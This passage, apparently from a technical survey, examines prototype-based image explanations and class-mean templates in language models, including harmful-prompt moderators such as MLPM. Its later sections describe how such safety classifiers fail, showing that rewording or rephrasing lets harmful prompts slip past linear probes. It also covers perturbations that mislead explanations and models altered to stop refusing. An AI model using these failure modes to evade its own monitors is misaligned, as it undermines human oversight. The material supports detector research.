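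This shows exactly which pixels contributed to a match, but the matrix changes with every image. If the highlighted pixels cover a zebra's flank, they don't show whether the encoder responded to the stripes' width, contrast or direction. SIC also requires training a B-cos network, so it can't explain a decision that an ordinary network has already made.

### Whether the prototypes shown settle the decision

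The earlier penguin example from *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* showed that a list of ProtoPNet's strongest matches can be too short to determine the decision. The number of matches that would be enough can be calculated from the numbers behind the example.

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
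| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor logit is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal logit is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts "royal penguin".

An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's activations that guarantees the predicted class, so every other image for which those facts hold must get the same class. When the explanation lists the k strongest matches, the facts are that the listed prototypes have exactly the listed scores and that no other prototype scores higher than the lowest of them.

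Testing a list means assuming the worst case for each rival class in turn. Every unlisted prototype that favours the rival gets the highest score allowed, and every other unlisted prototype gets zero. If the predicted class still outscores every rival, the list is sufficient. If not, the procedure adds the next strongest match and repeats the test.

With only the royal's beak on the list, the other scores could be as high as 8. In the worst case, the emperor gets 80 + 80 + 56 = 216 and the royal gets 40 + 80 = 120, so the list is not sufficient. Adding the emperor's neck patch limits the remaining scores to 3. The emperor can then get at most 30 + 30 + 21 = 81, while the royal gets 15 + 80 = 95, so the two strongest matches are sufficient, although one of them is evidence against the prediction.

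Real networks needed much longer lists of matches to guarantee a prediction. The 2025 paper trained one ProtoPNet per image collection, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of matches needed.

| Images | Prototypes at the start | Needed for correct predictions | Needed for incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 8.8 | None in the sample |
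| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| Oxford pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Oxford flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Stanford cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CUB-200 birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

The paper concludes that nearly all ordinary ProtoPNet explanations from these models are misleading, because ten matches usually don't guarantee the class. This is convincing for most of the collections but less so for the cars, where correct predictions needed 12.3 matches on average and many could still have needed fewer than ten.

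The worst case may also be too pessimistic, because it includes combinations of scores that are within the limits but that no photograph could produce. A shorter list might therefore be enough for all real images, even though this test can't prove it.

The distances between prototypes can be used to rule out impossible combinations. If a region is 0.5 from one prototype, and that prototype is 3 from another, the region must be between 2.5 and 3.5 from the second. Its similarity to the second prototype must then be between about 0.08 and 0.15, so the explanation doesn't need to list that similarity. With this method, an explanation consists of pairs of one region and one prototype. On CIFAR-10, where the encoder output had only one region, the average explanation for a correct prediction fell from 36.9 matches to 6.6 pairs.

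On the bird images, with 49 regions, correct predictions needed an average of 671 pairs, while incorrect ones needed all 98,000. The paper suggests that a long explanation could indicate an uncertain prediction. The logits may already provide much of this information, though, since a narrow lead over the runner-up tends to require a longer list because unlisted matches could more easily overturn it.

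## Showing the match to people

People can read the toy template (8, 6) only because they know what its two units mean. Someone has to turn a template with 512 unnamed units into a picture before a doctor or a birdwatcher can use it. Common options are to show the nearest training image, decode the activations into an image, generate a new image that excites the same units, or mark the matching region on the photograph. All of these add information that was not in the activations, and a viewer usually can't tell which parts were added.

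### The nearest training image

The option that takes the least work is to show the training image whose activations are closest to the template, as KMEx does. ProtoPNet does this for parts of images. Its training sets each prototype to the activations of a real patch, so the patch shown has exactly the same activations as the prototype.

A photograph shows far more than its activations capture, though. Suppose the training image nearest to the zebra mean shows a zebra drinking from a river at dusk. The toy network has no unit for water or light, but a viewer could easily conclude that the network responds to riverbanks. Showing several of the nearest images helps. If the next two zebras stand in a zoo and on dry grass, the river can't be what makes all three match. The images may still share features that are irrelevant to the match, such as ears, which every zebra has whether or not the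 network responds to them.

### Decoding the activations

Li and colleagues trained an encoder and a decoder together. ClaDec, the method in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, leaves an existing classifier unchanged and trains only a decoder to reconstruct the input image from one layer's activations. Details missing from the reconstruction can indicate what the layer has discarded, because the decoder can't recover that information.

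However, when the activations leave a pixel undetermined, the decoder fills it in with an average. Training minimises squared error, so the best output is the pixel's mean value over all the training images with those activations. If half the handbags with the same activations are dark (0.2) and half are light (0.8), the decoder outputs mid-grey (0.5) for all of them. A viewer might think the network detected a mid-grey bag, when the layer kept no information about the bag's shade.

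The decoder's limits also cause blur, so ClaDec includes a reference network with the same architecture, whose encoder is trained for reconstructing the image rather than classifying it. The user compares the original with both reconstructions and attributes to the classifier only the changes that are missing from the reference reconstruction. For handbags, both reconstructions lost the fine texture, but only the classifier's version lost the grey tones and moved closer to a typical bag shape.

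Decoding several layers can show where a mistake arises. In one example, a network classified a handwritten 9 as a 7. The reconstruction from the third-last layer still looked like a 9 with a small gap in its loop, the gap was wider one layer later, and the reconstruction from the last layer was a 7. In another example, a network misclassified a photograph of a black girl, and the reconstruction from the last layer showed a white woman. This result is harder to interpret because the decoder would fill in missing details with the most common faces in its training data. We therefore can't tell from the picture whether the layer encoded a different appearance or only lost information about the girl's.

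The paper checked that the reconstructions reflect the classifier by training new classifiers on them. For a ResNet and the small photographs of CIFAR-100, ClaDec's reconstructions from the second-last layer gave an accuracy of 60.2%, against 53.2% for the reference network's, even though the reference network's were closer to the originals. ClaDec's reconstructions had kept more of the information that distinguishes the classes. At the last layer, which has only one number per class, they gave a lower accuracy than the reference network's, 38.9% against 50.8%.

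A sharp reconstruction doesn't show that the classifier is good. The decoder's error was lower with a classifier that had random, untrained weights (5.4) than with a fully trained one (6.1). Random layers preserve the differences between images fairly well, while training discards differences that don't help predict the labels.

Nor does a detail in the picture have to matter to the decision. A decoder would draw the toy zebra's mane, because the activations contain it, although the head gives the mane no weight. ClaDec has a setting, α, that brings the picture closer to the classifier:

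decoder's training error = (1 − α) × reconstruction error + α × classification error

The second term is high when the classifier gives the reconstructed image the wrong label. With a VGG network, raising α from 0 to 0.9 increased accuracy from 88.2% to 90.1% for new classifiers trained on the pictures. At α = 1, accuracy was 90.3%, but people could no longer recognise anything in the pictures.

The paper also reports a study with 59 participants, most of whom knew nothing about deep learning. Each compared five pictures of clothing with their reconstructions and described in writing what the AI had kept and changed. About 98% of the 295 answers were valid. Two thirds mentioned the overall shape, 29% colour or grey tone, and 24% pattern or texture, but the instructions had already named shape, texture and grey tone. Participants didn't see the reference reconstructions. The study shows that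 laypeople can describe how two pictures differ, but it didn't test whether they could predict anything about the classifier.

### Generating a prototype

Both methods require a collection of images, which a hospital may be unable to release. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) instead needs only the trained classifier and FLUX.1-schnell, a model that generates images from text.

1. For each unit, have the generator draw the classes by name, and keep the name whose picture excites that unit most purely.
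2. Rotate the activation vectors so that each new unit responds to a single visual feature, and rotate the head's weights to match.
3. Alternate between adjusting the rotation and adjusting the numbers that encode each text prompt, so that the pictures excite their units more purely.
4. For a new photograph, find the units that contribute most to the predicted class and show pictures generated from their prompts.

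Purity is a unit's activation divided by the length of the activation vector at that location in the image. At a location with activations (3, 4), the second unit has a purity of 0.8. A rotation matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) turns the vector into (5, 0), so the first new unit has a purity of 1. Applying the same rotation to the head's weights changes (1, 1) to (1.4, −0.2), which keeps the logit at 7.

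The rotation can't change a prediction, and a ResNet-34 on ImageNet scored 73.3% with or without it. Borycki and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of faithfulness, but it covers only the logits. The generator draws the pictures from prompts, and a penalty keeps those prompts close to the class names they started from. If the prompt for a stripe unit started as "zebra", the generator will probably draw a whole zebra standing on grass. ProDG puts a box around the most active region, which helps, but the generator still added the animal and the grass.

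The generator may also leave out the feature that an explanation should expose. The network in Dreyer and colleagues' study had learned to associate Chinese watermarks with cartons, but a generator prompted with "carton" is unlikely to include a watermark. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail on concepts the generator hasn't learned and that specialised fields would need their own generators. The hospital that can't release its scans would therefore need a generator trained on scans.

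The ProDG user study is weak evidence for the method. Participants saw explanations built from strongly activated classes and from random classes, and were asked which better matched a photograph. On ImageNet they were right 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% and 59% for EPIC and InfoDisent, two methods that cut prototypes out of real images. The questionnaire used only three ImageNet photographs and three of birds, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants. A good generator can also do well on this task by producing pictures that resemble the photograph, whatever the classifier did.

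Participants also ranked the methods by how well they reflected the model's decision. With 1 as the best possible rank, ProDG averaged 1.85, InfoDisent 1.95 and EPIC 2.20. The paper reports that the 0.10 gap between ProDG and InfoDisent is significant but the 0.35 gap between ProDG and EPIC is not. These claims can't both be right, because the test applies the same threshold to all gaps.

### Marking the matching region

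ProtoPNet marks the part of a photograph that matched a prototype. It stretches the 7 × 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the image and draws a box around the highest values. In an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. But the activations in a cell can depend on a much larger area, sometimes the whole image, because convolutional layers mix neighbouring regions. Placing the box this way assumes that a cell's activations mainly reflect the pixels it covers, which the network doesn't guarantee.

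In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested whether a map marks the right pixels. They masked the pixels the map ranked highest, in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the image, and measured how much of the similarity to the prototype remained. The similarity should fall quickly if the map is right.

They compared the stretched grid with two maps that trace the similarity score back through the encoder. Smoothgrads averages the gradient over ten noisy copies of the image and multiplies the result by the input. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that starts from the similarity score instead of a logit. The table gives the share of the similarity that remained for matched regions in test images, averaged over the whole range of deletions. Lower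 is better. All the networks used a ResNet-50 encoder.

| Network and images | Stretched grid | Smoothgrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71.0% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88.0% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 90.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% |

For ProtoTree on birds, deleting the pixels that the standard map marks as decisive barely changed the match. The maps differ less on cropped photographs, probably because the bird fills most of the frame and even a poor map highlights it. PRP was the most faithful in all four rows, though Smoothgrads did slightly better with a VGG-19 encoder. PRP took about 1.4 times as long to compute.

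Poor maps also made the networks look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a prototype as background if less than 5% of its most important pixels lay on the bird. By the standard map, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matched regions in test images were background. By PRP, both figures were 0.5%, and only one prototype was background. Pruning ProtoTree based on the standard map would have removed a third of its prototypes unnecessarily. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the opposite error, in which imprecise maps hid a network's reliance on a shortcut feature.

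A more faithful map isn't always easier to understand. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, looked at a ProtoPNet prototype for the red-breasted merganser, a duck. ProtoPNet's box showed the back of the duck's head, while PRP highlighted the beak. In most of their examples PRP picked out nearby edges, which is more precise, but viewers still have to guess what the edges have in common. Several prototypes also repeated each other, and five of the ten for another bird, the western grebe, showed its neck.

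### Changes outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) took the strongest match in an image and altered only pixels outside its box, choosing the changes that reduced the similarity most. If the box contained everything that mattered, the similarity would stay the same.

Their benchmark measures how far the box moves, how much the similarity falls, how many prototypes of other classes overtake the original one, and how much accuracy drops. The movement score is 1 minus the ratio of the old and new boxes' overlap to the total area they cover. If a 100 × 100 pixel box shifts sideways by half its width, the overlap is 5,000 pixels and the total area is 15,000, so the score is 0.67. In one of their illustrations, changing only the surroundings cut the similarity by 75%.

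These alterations are deliberately chosen to be the most damaging, so a bad score proves that the background can control a match, but not that ordinary backgrounds often do.

Sacha and colleagues also propose a remedy for networks still in training. The network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's matching region blacked out, and the training objective penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover one to six random rectangles in half of the training images, so the network learns to work with local information. They report that the remedy reduces the misalignment.

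Another option is to build the limit into the architecture. BagNet, an image classifier that adds up evidence from small regions, computes each region's evidence from that region alone, so pixels elsewhere can't affect it. This also means that no region's evidence can reflect how distant parts of the object fit together. SIC instead draws on a wide area of the image and traces each pixel's exact contribution to a match through its B-cos layers. For an ordinary, already-trained ProtoPNet, PRP is the practical choice.

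### Alike to the network but not to the eye

Even a perfectly placed box can show a match that makes no sense to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, point out that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when people see them as similar. They found cases where the network scored patches as similar but people saw no resemblance, and the reverse.

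In the first experiment, they chose a correctly classified bird photograph and a prototype of a bird's head that matched the head in the photograph. They then changed the pixels in the relevant patches by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, over 40 small steps, to maximise

average similarity at the stomach − average similarity at the head

The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had originally given the head. People could not see the change to the image, and the network still classified the species correctly. A check that looks only for changed predictions would miss this attack on the explanation.

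In a second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on the 200 bird species after compressing the images of 100 randomly chosen species as JPEGs at 20% quality. Such a difference could easily arise by accident when training images come from different sources. They then gave the networks compressed and uncompressed copies of the same test image. The copies look nearly identical to a person, but accuracy and the similarity to the best-matching prototype both fell sharply without compression. The networks had learned to treat compression marks as evidence for a species, but the explanation showed two patches of bird side by side, with nothing to indicate the role of compression.

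Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated both effects with three encoders, but mainly through examples, so they did not establish how common such failures are. Training on altered or deliberately perturbed images made ProtoPNets more robust but somewhat less accurate.

*Birds look like cars* (2025) considers an attacker who controls the model. The attacker can move the prototypes onto patches from unrelated images instead of the training images, so that a bird classifier's prototypes come from pictures of something else and explain nothing. Each stored prototype still matches its displayed patch, so checking for that match wouldn't catch the attack. A better check is to search trusted bird photographs for the patches closest to each prototype. If the prototype still works as a bird detector, some of those patches will show birds.

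### What people conclude from the pictures

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is the largest of these human studies, with nearly 1,000 participants. It covered two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two heatmap methods, BagNet and GradCAM. Much of the testing used bird species, which few participants could have identified themselves, and the researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

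In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations gave participants only a little information about whether a prediction was correct.

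Participants still liked having the explanations. They said they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise the design of HIVE. Its participants gave fine-grained ratings, which different people use differently. They saw ProtoPNet's boxes, which can cover more than the matching area, but not the similarity scores that the network uses. In the 2023 study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between pairs, with the options "both" and "none", and saw only the most active area outlined. Workers had to pass a test first, and two of every ten questions were checks.

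Three tests measured whether a prototype showed a meaningful part of the object (1,304 pairs), whether a prototype and its matched region showed the same thing (1,984 pairs), and whether people could predict the network's decision (607 explanation sets). The first two used images of birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives.

| Network | Prototype acceptable | Prototype and region alike | Decision predicted |
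|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |

Davoodi and colleagues included ACE as a baseline, which clusters pieces of images without building a classifier. ACE scored 53.3% on the first test and 30.6% on the second. Most of the networks barely beat it at finding regions that people considered similar to the prototype. Even TesNet, whose prototypes nearly everyone could interpret, more than half the time matched them to regions that looked different.

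A result from the same study suggests why. With a single prototype for each of the seven animal groups, TesNet still reached about 88% accuracy, although the matched regions looked very little like the prototypes. A classifier only needs the right class's prototype to be closer to the image region than the others are, even if it isn't close. The striped deckchair matched "zebra" in the same way.

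The high scores in the last column are not directly comparable with HIVE's 40%, because HIVE asked people which prediction was correct, while Davoodi and colleagues asked which prediction the network had made. Their explanations also made the task easier, because they showed the ten strongest matches with a relative score and a number for each prototype's class. If eight of the ten carry the number 57, a person can answer "57" without looking at the pictures. The researchers also kept only images for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision.

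That filter mattered most for ProtoPool, whose prototypes can each belong to several classes. Only 12% of its decisions on birds stayed the same when it used just its ten strongest prototypes, and 39% when it used 100 of its 202. Even on the remaining, favourable images, people correctly predicted fewer than half of its decisions.

### Convincing matches for wrong predictions

A wrong prediction often comes with a good match because the network picks the match from so many candidates. For each bird species, ProtoPNet compares ten prototypes with 49 regions, which makes 490 comparisons. If a random pair of patches had a 1% chance of looking alike to a person, and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one of the 490 pairs looked alike would be 1 − 0.99^490, or about 99%. Real comparisons aren't independent, and the network may not pick the pair a person would, but showing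 only the best matches will tend to make the evidence look stronger than it is as a whole.

Many errors also involve classes that are similar. The toy network labels a horse in a striped blanket as a zebra. An explanation that shows the blanket next to a zebra's flank is accurate, because both have stripes and the stripes determined the prediction. The viewer takes this resemblance as support for the label, although the photograph might match a horse prototype just as well in every other respect.

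How much to trust a convincing match depends on how often wrong predictions also produce one. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, and people find 60% of the explanations for its wrong predictions convincing, as in HIVE, and 70% of those for its correct ones, a figure assumed for illustration. Out of 1,000 predictions, 560 are correct and have a convincing explanation, while 120 are wrong and have one. A prediction with a convincing explanation therefore has a 560/680, or about 82%, chance of being right, barely more than the 80% for all predictions.

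Also showing the best matches for rival classes would at least let people see that the blanketed horse has a horse's head, but HIVE's participants saw four sets of matches side by side and still chose the wrong one most of the time. Telling people how often similar matches have been right may help more. If 430 of 500 held-out photographs with a comparable zebra score showed zebras, the display can show "86% correct" next to the two striped patches.

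## Class templates in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each layer it computes an activation vector for every token, so a prompt of 20 tokens produces 20 vectors per layer. Building class templates for text therefore requires choosing a token as well as a layer. Researchers usually choose the last token of the prompt because, in models that generate text, each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt.

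The rest of the procedure is the same as for images. The templates could be, for example, the average vectors of harmful and harmless requests.

The choice of token can change the templates a great deal. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared using the last token's activations with using each unit's highest activation over all the tokens. In the same layer of the same models, the two methods gave directions for separating harmful from harmless prompts that were about 73 degrees apart. Both directions separated the prompts well, so neither can be considered the model's only representation of harm.

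### The difference between two means

With two classes, the nearest-class-mean rule needs only one direction. Comparing the rule's linear scores for the two classes, h·μ − ‖μ‖²/2, shows that a prompt with activations h is closer to the harmful mean when

h·(μ_harmful − μ_harmless) > m·(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

where m is the midpoint between the two means. The vector μ_harmful − μ_harmless is the difference-of-means direction. The rule projects the prompt onto this direction and calls it harmful if the result is higher than the midpoint's.

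Suppose the harmful mean is (6, 2) and the harmless mean is (2, 4). The direction is (4, −2), and the midpoint (4, 3) has a projection of 16 − 6 = 10. A prompt at (5, 1) has a projection of 20 − 2 = 18, which is above 10, so the rule classifies it as harmful. The prompt is also closer to the harmful mean, with a squared distance of 2, compared with 18 for the harmless mean.

Changing the threshold keeps the direction the same, but the classifier no longer always picks the class with the nearest mean. People often raise the threshold to avoid false alarms. Llorente-Saguer computed the direction from 100 prompts per class in 12 small models. The average AUROC, here the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 97.5%. But with the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the method caught 70.6% of harmful ones. A direction optimised to rank the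 prompts correctly had a similar AUROC, 98.2%, but caught 79.7%.

### Moderating prompts with templates

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, built a complete moderation system, MLPM, from class means.

1. Run labelled prompts through the language model and record the last token's activations at every layer.
2. At each layer, compute the mean of the safe prompts, the mean of the harmful prompts, and one covariance shared by both.
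3. For a new prompt, turn its Mahalanobis distances from the two means into a probability of harm at each layer.
4. Add up these probabilities using learned weights, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.
5. Convert the sum into a final probability.

For step 3, the standard formula for two equally common classes is

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d²_safe − d²_harmful)/2))

If the squared distances are 9 from the safe mean and 5 from the harmful mean, the probability that the prompt is harmful is about 88%. The language model already computes the activations to answer the prompt, so MLPM adds less than 0.001% to the computation needed to process it.

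Chrabąszcz and colleagues used the training prompts of WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They tested MLPM on eight collections and measured its F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful. The table shows the average F1 with four language models and with simpler versions of the method.

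| Distance and layers | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, last layer | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Euclidean, several layers | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers (MLPM) | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

Mahalanobis distance made the larger difference, which fits the earlier finding that a few units can dominate plain distances in language models.

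The usual alternative is a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful prompts. Of the five tested, WildGuard scored highest at 88.9, followed by Granite Guardian (85.6), LlamaGuard 3 (79.6), Aegis (78.8) and ShieldGemma (73.1). MLPM beat WildGuard only with OLMo2. WildGuard's developers had fine-tuned a Mistral model on data from the same WildGuardMix collection, so the closest comparison is with MLPM on Mistral, which scored just over one point lower. Class means therefore nearly matched a fully trained classifier with a tiny fraction of the computation.

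The averages make every detector look better than it is, because two of the eight collections contain only harmful prompts and a third is 90% harmful. A detector that flagged every prompt would average about 71, not far below ShieldGemma. The results on seven collections of ordinary prompts, such as maths problems and programming tasks, are more reassuring. MLPM with OLMo2 flagged an average of only 0.8% of them.

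MLPM also works with few examples. With OLMo2, 100 training prompts gave an average F1 of 85.7 and 1,000 gave 87.1, compared with 90.2 for the full set. Mistral needed more data, scoring 79.6 with 100 prompts, 85.1 with 1,000 and 87.3 with the full set.

In a test of the whole system, Mistral gave a harmful answer to 78% of harmful prompts. Refusing every prompt that MLPM flagged reduced this to 16%, but raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 1.9% to 6.2%. MLPM's errors were concentrated in subtle categories. It misclassified 24% of the prompts about stereotypes and discrimination with all four language models, but none of those about cyberattacks.

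### Information present and information used

MLPM classifies prompts only by their distances from the templates, so those distances fully explain why it flags a prompt. However, they don't show that the language model uses the same information when it answers.

Some of the 12 models Llorente-Saguer tested had been altered by other people to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. The templates separated harmful from harmless prompts about equally well in the altered and original versions, with AUROCs within 0.3 percentage points of each other. The information was still present in the altered models, although they no longer acted on it by refusing.

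When the language model outputs the label itself, for example by answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether a prompt is harmful, the nearest template is a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. Even with a high AUROC, testing this hypothesis requires an intervention, such as shifting the activations from one mean towards the other and checking whether the answer changes. Llorente-Saguer describes a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues in which the difference of means at the last token passed such a test for refusal.

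### Tokens as classes

Every language model is also a classifier in a more basic sense, because its head assigns a logit to each possible next token. A token's template is the average last-layer activation over all the contexts it followed. If neural collapse held here, the token whose template is nearest to the current activation would be the one the model predicts.

Neural collapse probably won't hold fully in language models, for three reasons. The first is the number of classes. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained small language models, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on simple synthetic stories containing 29,233 different tokens. Each token is a class, and that many classes can't all be equally far apart in the last layer, which had at most 1,024 dimensions. Second, some tokens are far more common than others. Third, the same context can precede different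 tokens. More than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three quarters of those. The activations for these four words are the same each time and count towards the mean of every token that follows them, so training can't make them match each token's separate mean.

Even so, parts of neural collapse appeared as the models grew and trained for longer. Activations gathered more tightly around their class means, relative to the distances between means, and the head and the nearest class mean agreed more often on new text. But the head's weights did not align with the class means. The nearest template can therefore predict the next token correctly while giving the wrong impression of which activations the head relied on. Wu and Papyan studied only the first stage of training, in models far smaller than the ones used as assistants, so agreement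 has to be measured again for any other model.

### When the prompts differ in more than harm

A difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups of prompts. Suppose one unit has an activation of 2 for harmful content and 0 otherwise, and another has 4 for questions and 0 for statements. If all the harmful prompts are questions and all the harmless ones are statements, the means are (2, 4) and (0, 0). Their difference is the direction (2, 4), which gives sentence form twice the weight of harm, and the threshold is 10.

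| New prompt | Activations | Projection | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (2, 4) | 20 | Harmful |
| Harmless statement | (0, 0) | 0 | Harmless |
| Harmless question | (0, 4) | 16 | Harmful |
| Harmful statement | (2, 0) | 4 | Harmless |

The templates get every prompt right if the test set resembles the training set, and every prompt wrong if the forms are swapped.

Using matched pairs, in which the two prompts differ only in harm, fixes this problem. If half the pairs are questions and half are statements, the means become (2, 2) and (0, 2). The direction is then (2, 0) and the threshold is 2, so all four prompts in the table get the right label.

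Real prompt collections have similar confounds. Llorente-Saguer found that the harmful prompts in one widely used collection all ended with a full stop, while the harmless prompts from another collection usually didn't. A program that checked only the punctuation would have separated them almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before computing any means.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, measured how much confounds can reduce a classifier's accuracy. They trained linear classifiers on the last token's activations in seven language models, using harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless instructions from Alpaca. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on similar prompts, but recognised only 0.4% to 15.2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. This is worse than guessing, so the classifiers were systematically wrong, probably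 because AdvBench consists of instructions, which resemble the harmless training prompts in form.

To test the effect of wording, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in several collections of prompts with harmless ones, keeping the sentences otherwise the same. For AdvBench and HarmBench, the classifiers labelled only 21% to 37% of the resulting prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o had also rephrased the prompts, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had mostly learned something other than harmfulness, even though three of the language models labelled at least 96.5% of the original prompts correctly when asked directly whether they were safe.

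Class means have the same weakness as these classifiers, which weren't built from means. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Schwarz in which a difference-of-means direction had an AUROC above 99% on prompts from unrelated collections, but only 59% to 69% on harmful and harmless prompts matched in topic and form.

Researchers who study whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use also use matched prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs, each with the same task framed once as a test and once as real use. Using activations from the last token worked in five of the six models but was close to chance at most layers in the sixth, so the paper also reports results for an average over all tokens. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that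 one wording of each framing isn't enough, because the direction depends on the wording. It recommends combining several framings with identical task text, reporting the result for each, and comparing them with a direction built from prompts without relevant content.

Matching removes only the differences that someone has thought of. If the harmful prompt in every pair contains a violent word and the harmless one doesn't, the direction will still respond to violent words. Including harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, helps reduce this problem. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested MLPM on XSTest, which contains many such prompts. With Llama, the F1 score was 79.4 when the templates came from the Aegis collection and 97.4 when they came from WildGuardMix. The method was the same, so the gain came from the training prompts, probably because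 WildGuardMix includes harmless requests worded like attacks.

### New languages, datasets and model versions

Harmless prompts that sound harmful also change the results in other languages. Balani and Panda trained linear classifiers on English prompts and applied them to machine translations in nine languages. The table gives the AUROC for some of these languages with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Harmless prompts unlike the harmful ones | Harmless prompts that sound harmful |
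|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| French | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Hindi | 100.0% | 93.1% |
| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% |

On the easier test, an English direction appears to work in almost every language, but on the harder one it barely beats guessing in Amharic. Amharic had the worst translations, which may explain part of its drop. Translation quality doesn't explain the drop for Telugu, since Arabic and Vietnamese had translations of similar quality and lost less than four points. A second model showed the same pattern.

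Updating a language model can also make old templates unreliable. In three of the four model families that Llorente-Saguer tested, a direction from the original model still worked well after the model was trained to follow instructions. In Gemma-3, however, this training rotated the direction by 73 degrees. At a 1% false alarm rate, the old direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, while a new one caught 75.1%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found little loss in AUROC with rotations of up to 35 degrees. But thresholds set on one dataset didn't work on another, and the classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. Recalculating the means takes little compute, so it makes sense to do it for every model version and to reset the threshold on prompts from the intended use.

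*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) instead proposes changing the input by adding an instruction to classify the prompt. This makes the activations of harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate across datasets, even when the labels in the instruction are meaningless. The result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that language models do well when asked directly.

### Classifiers built on interpretable features

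A confound such as sentence form is hard to spot in a difference of means because the difference is a list of thousands of numbers for unnamed units. Dictionary learning partly solves this problem by rewriting each text's activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024) compared classifiers built on dictionary learning features with classifiers built on raw activations for recognising harmful prompts about biological weapons. One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. These instructions appeared mostly in the harmless prompts of the artificially generated training data, so the feature was a shortcut.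 Further tests showed that the classifier on raw activations depended on the same shortcut, although its weights had not revealed this.

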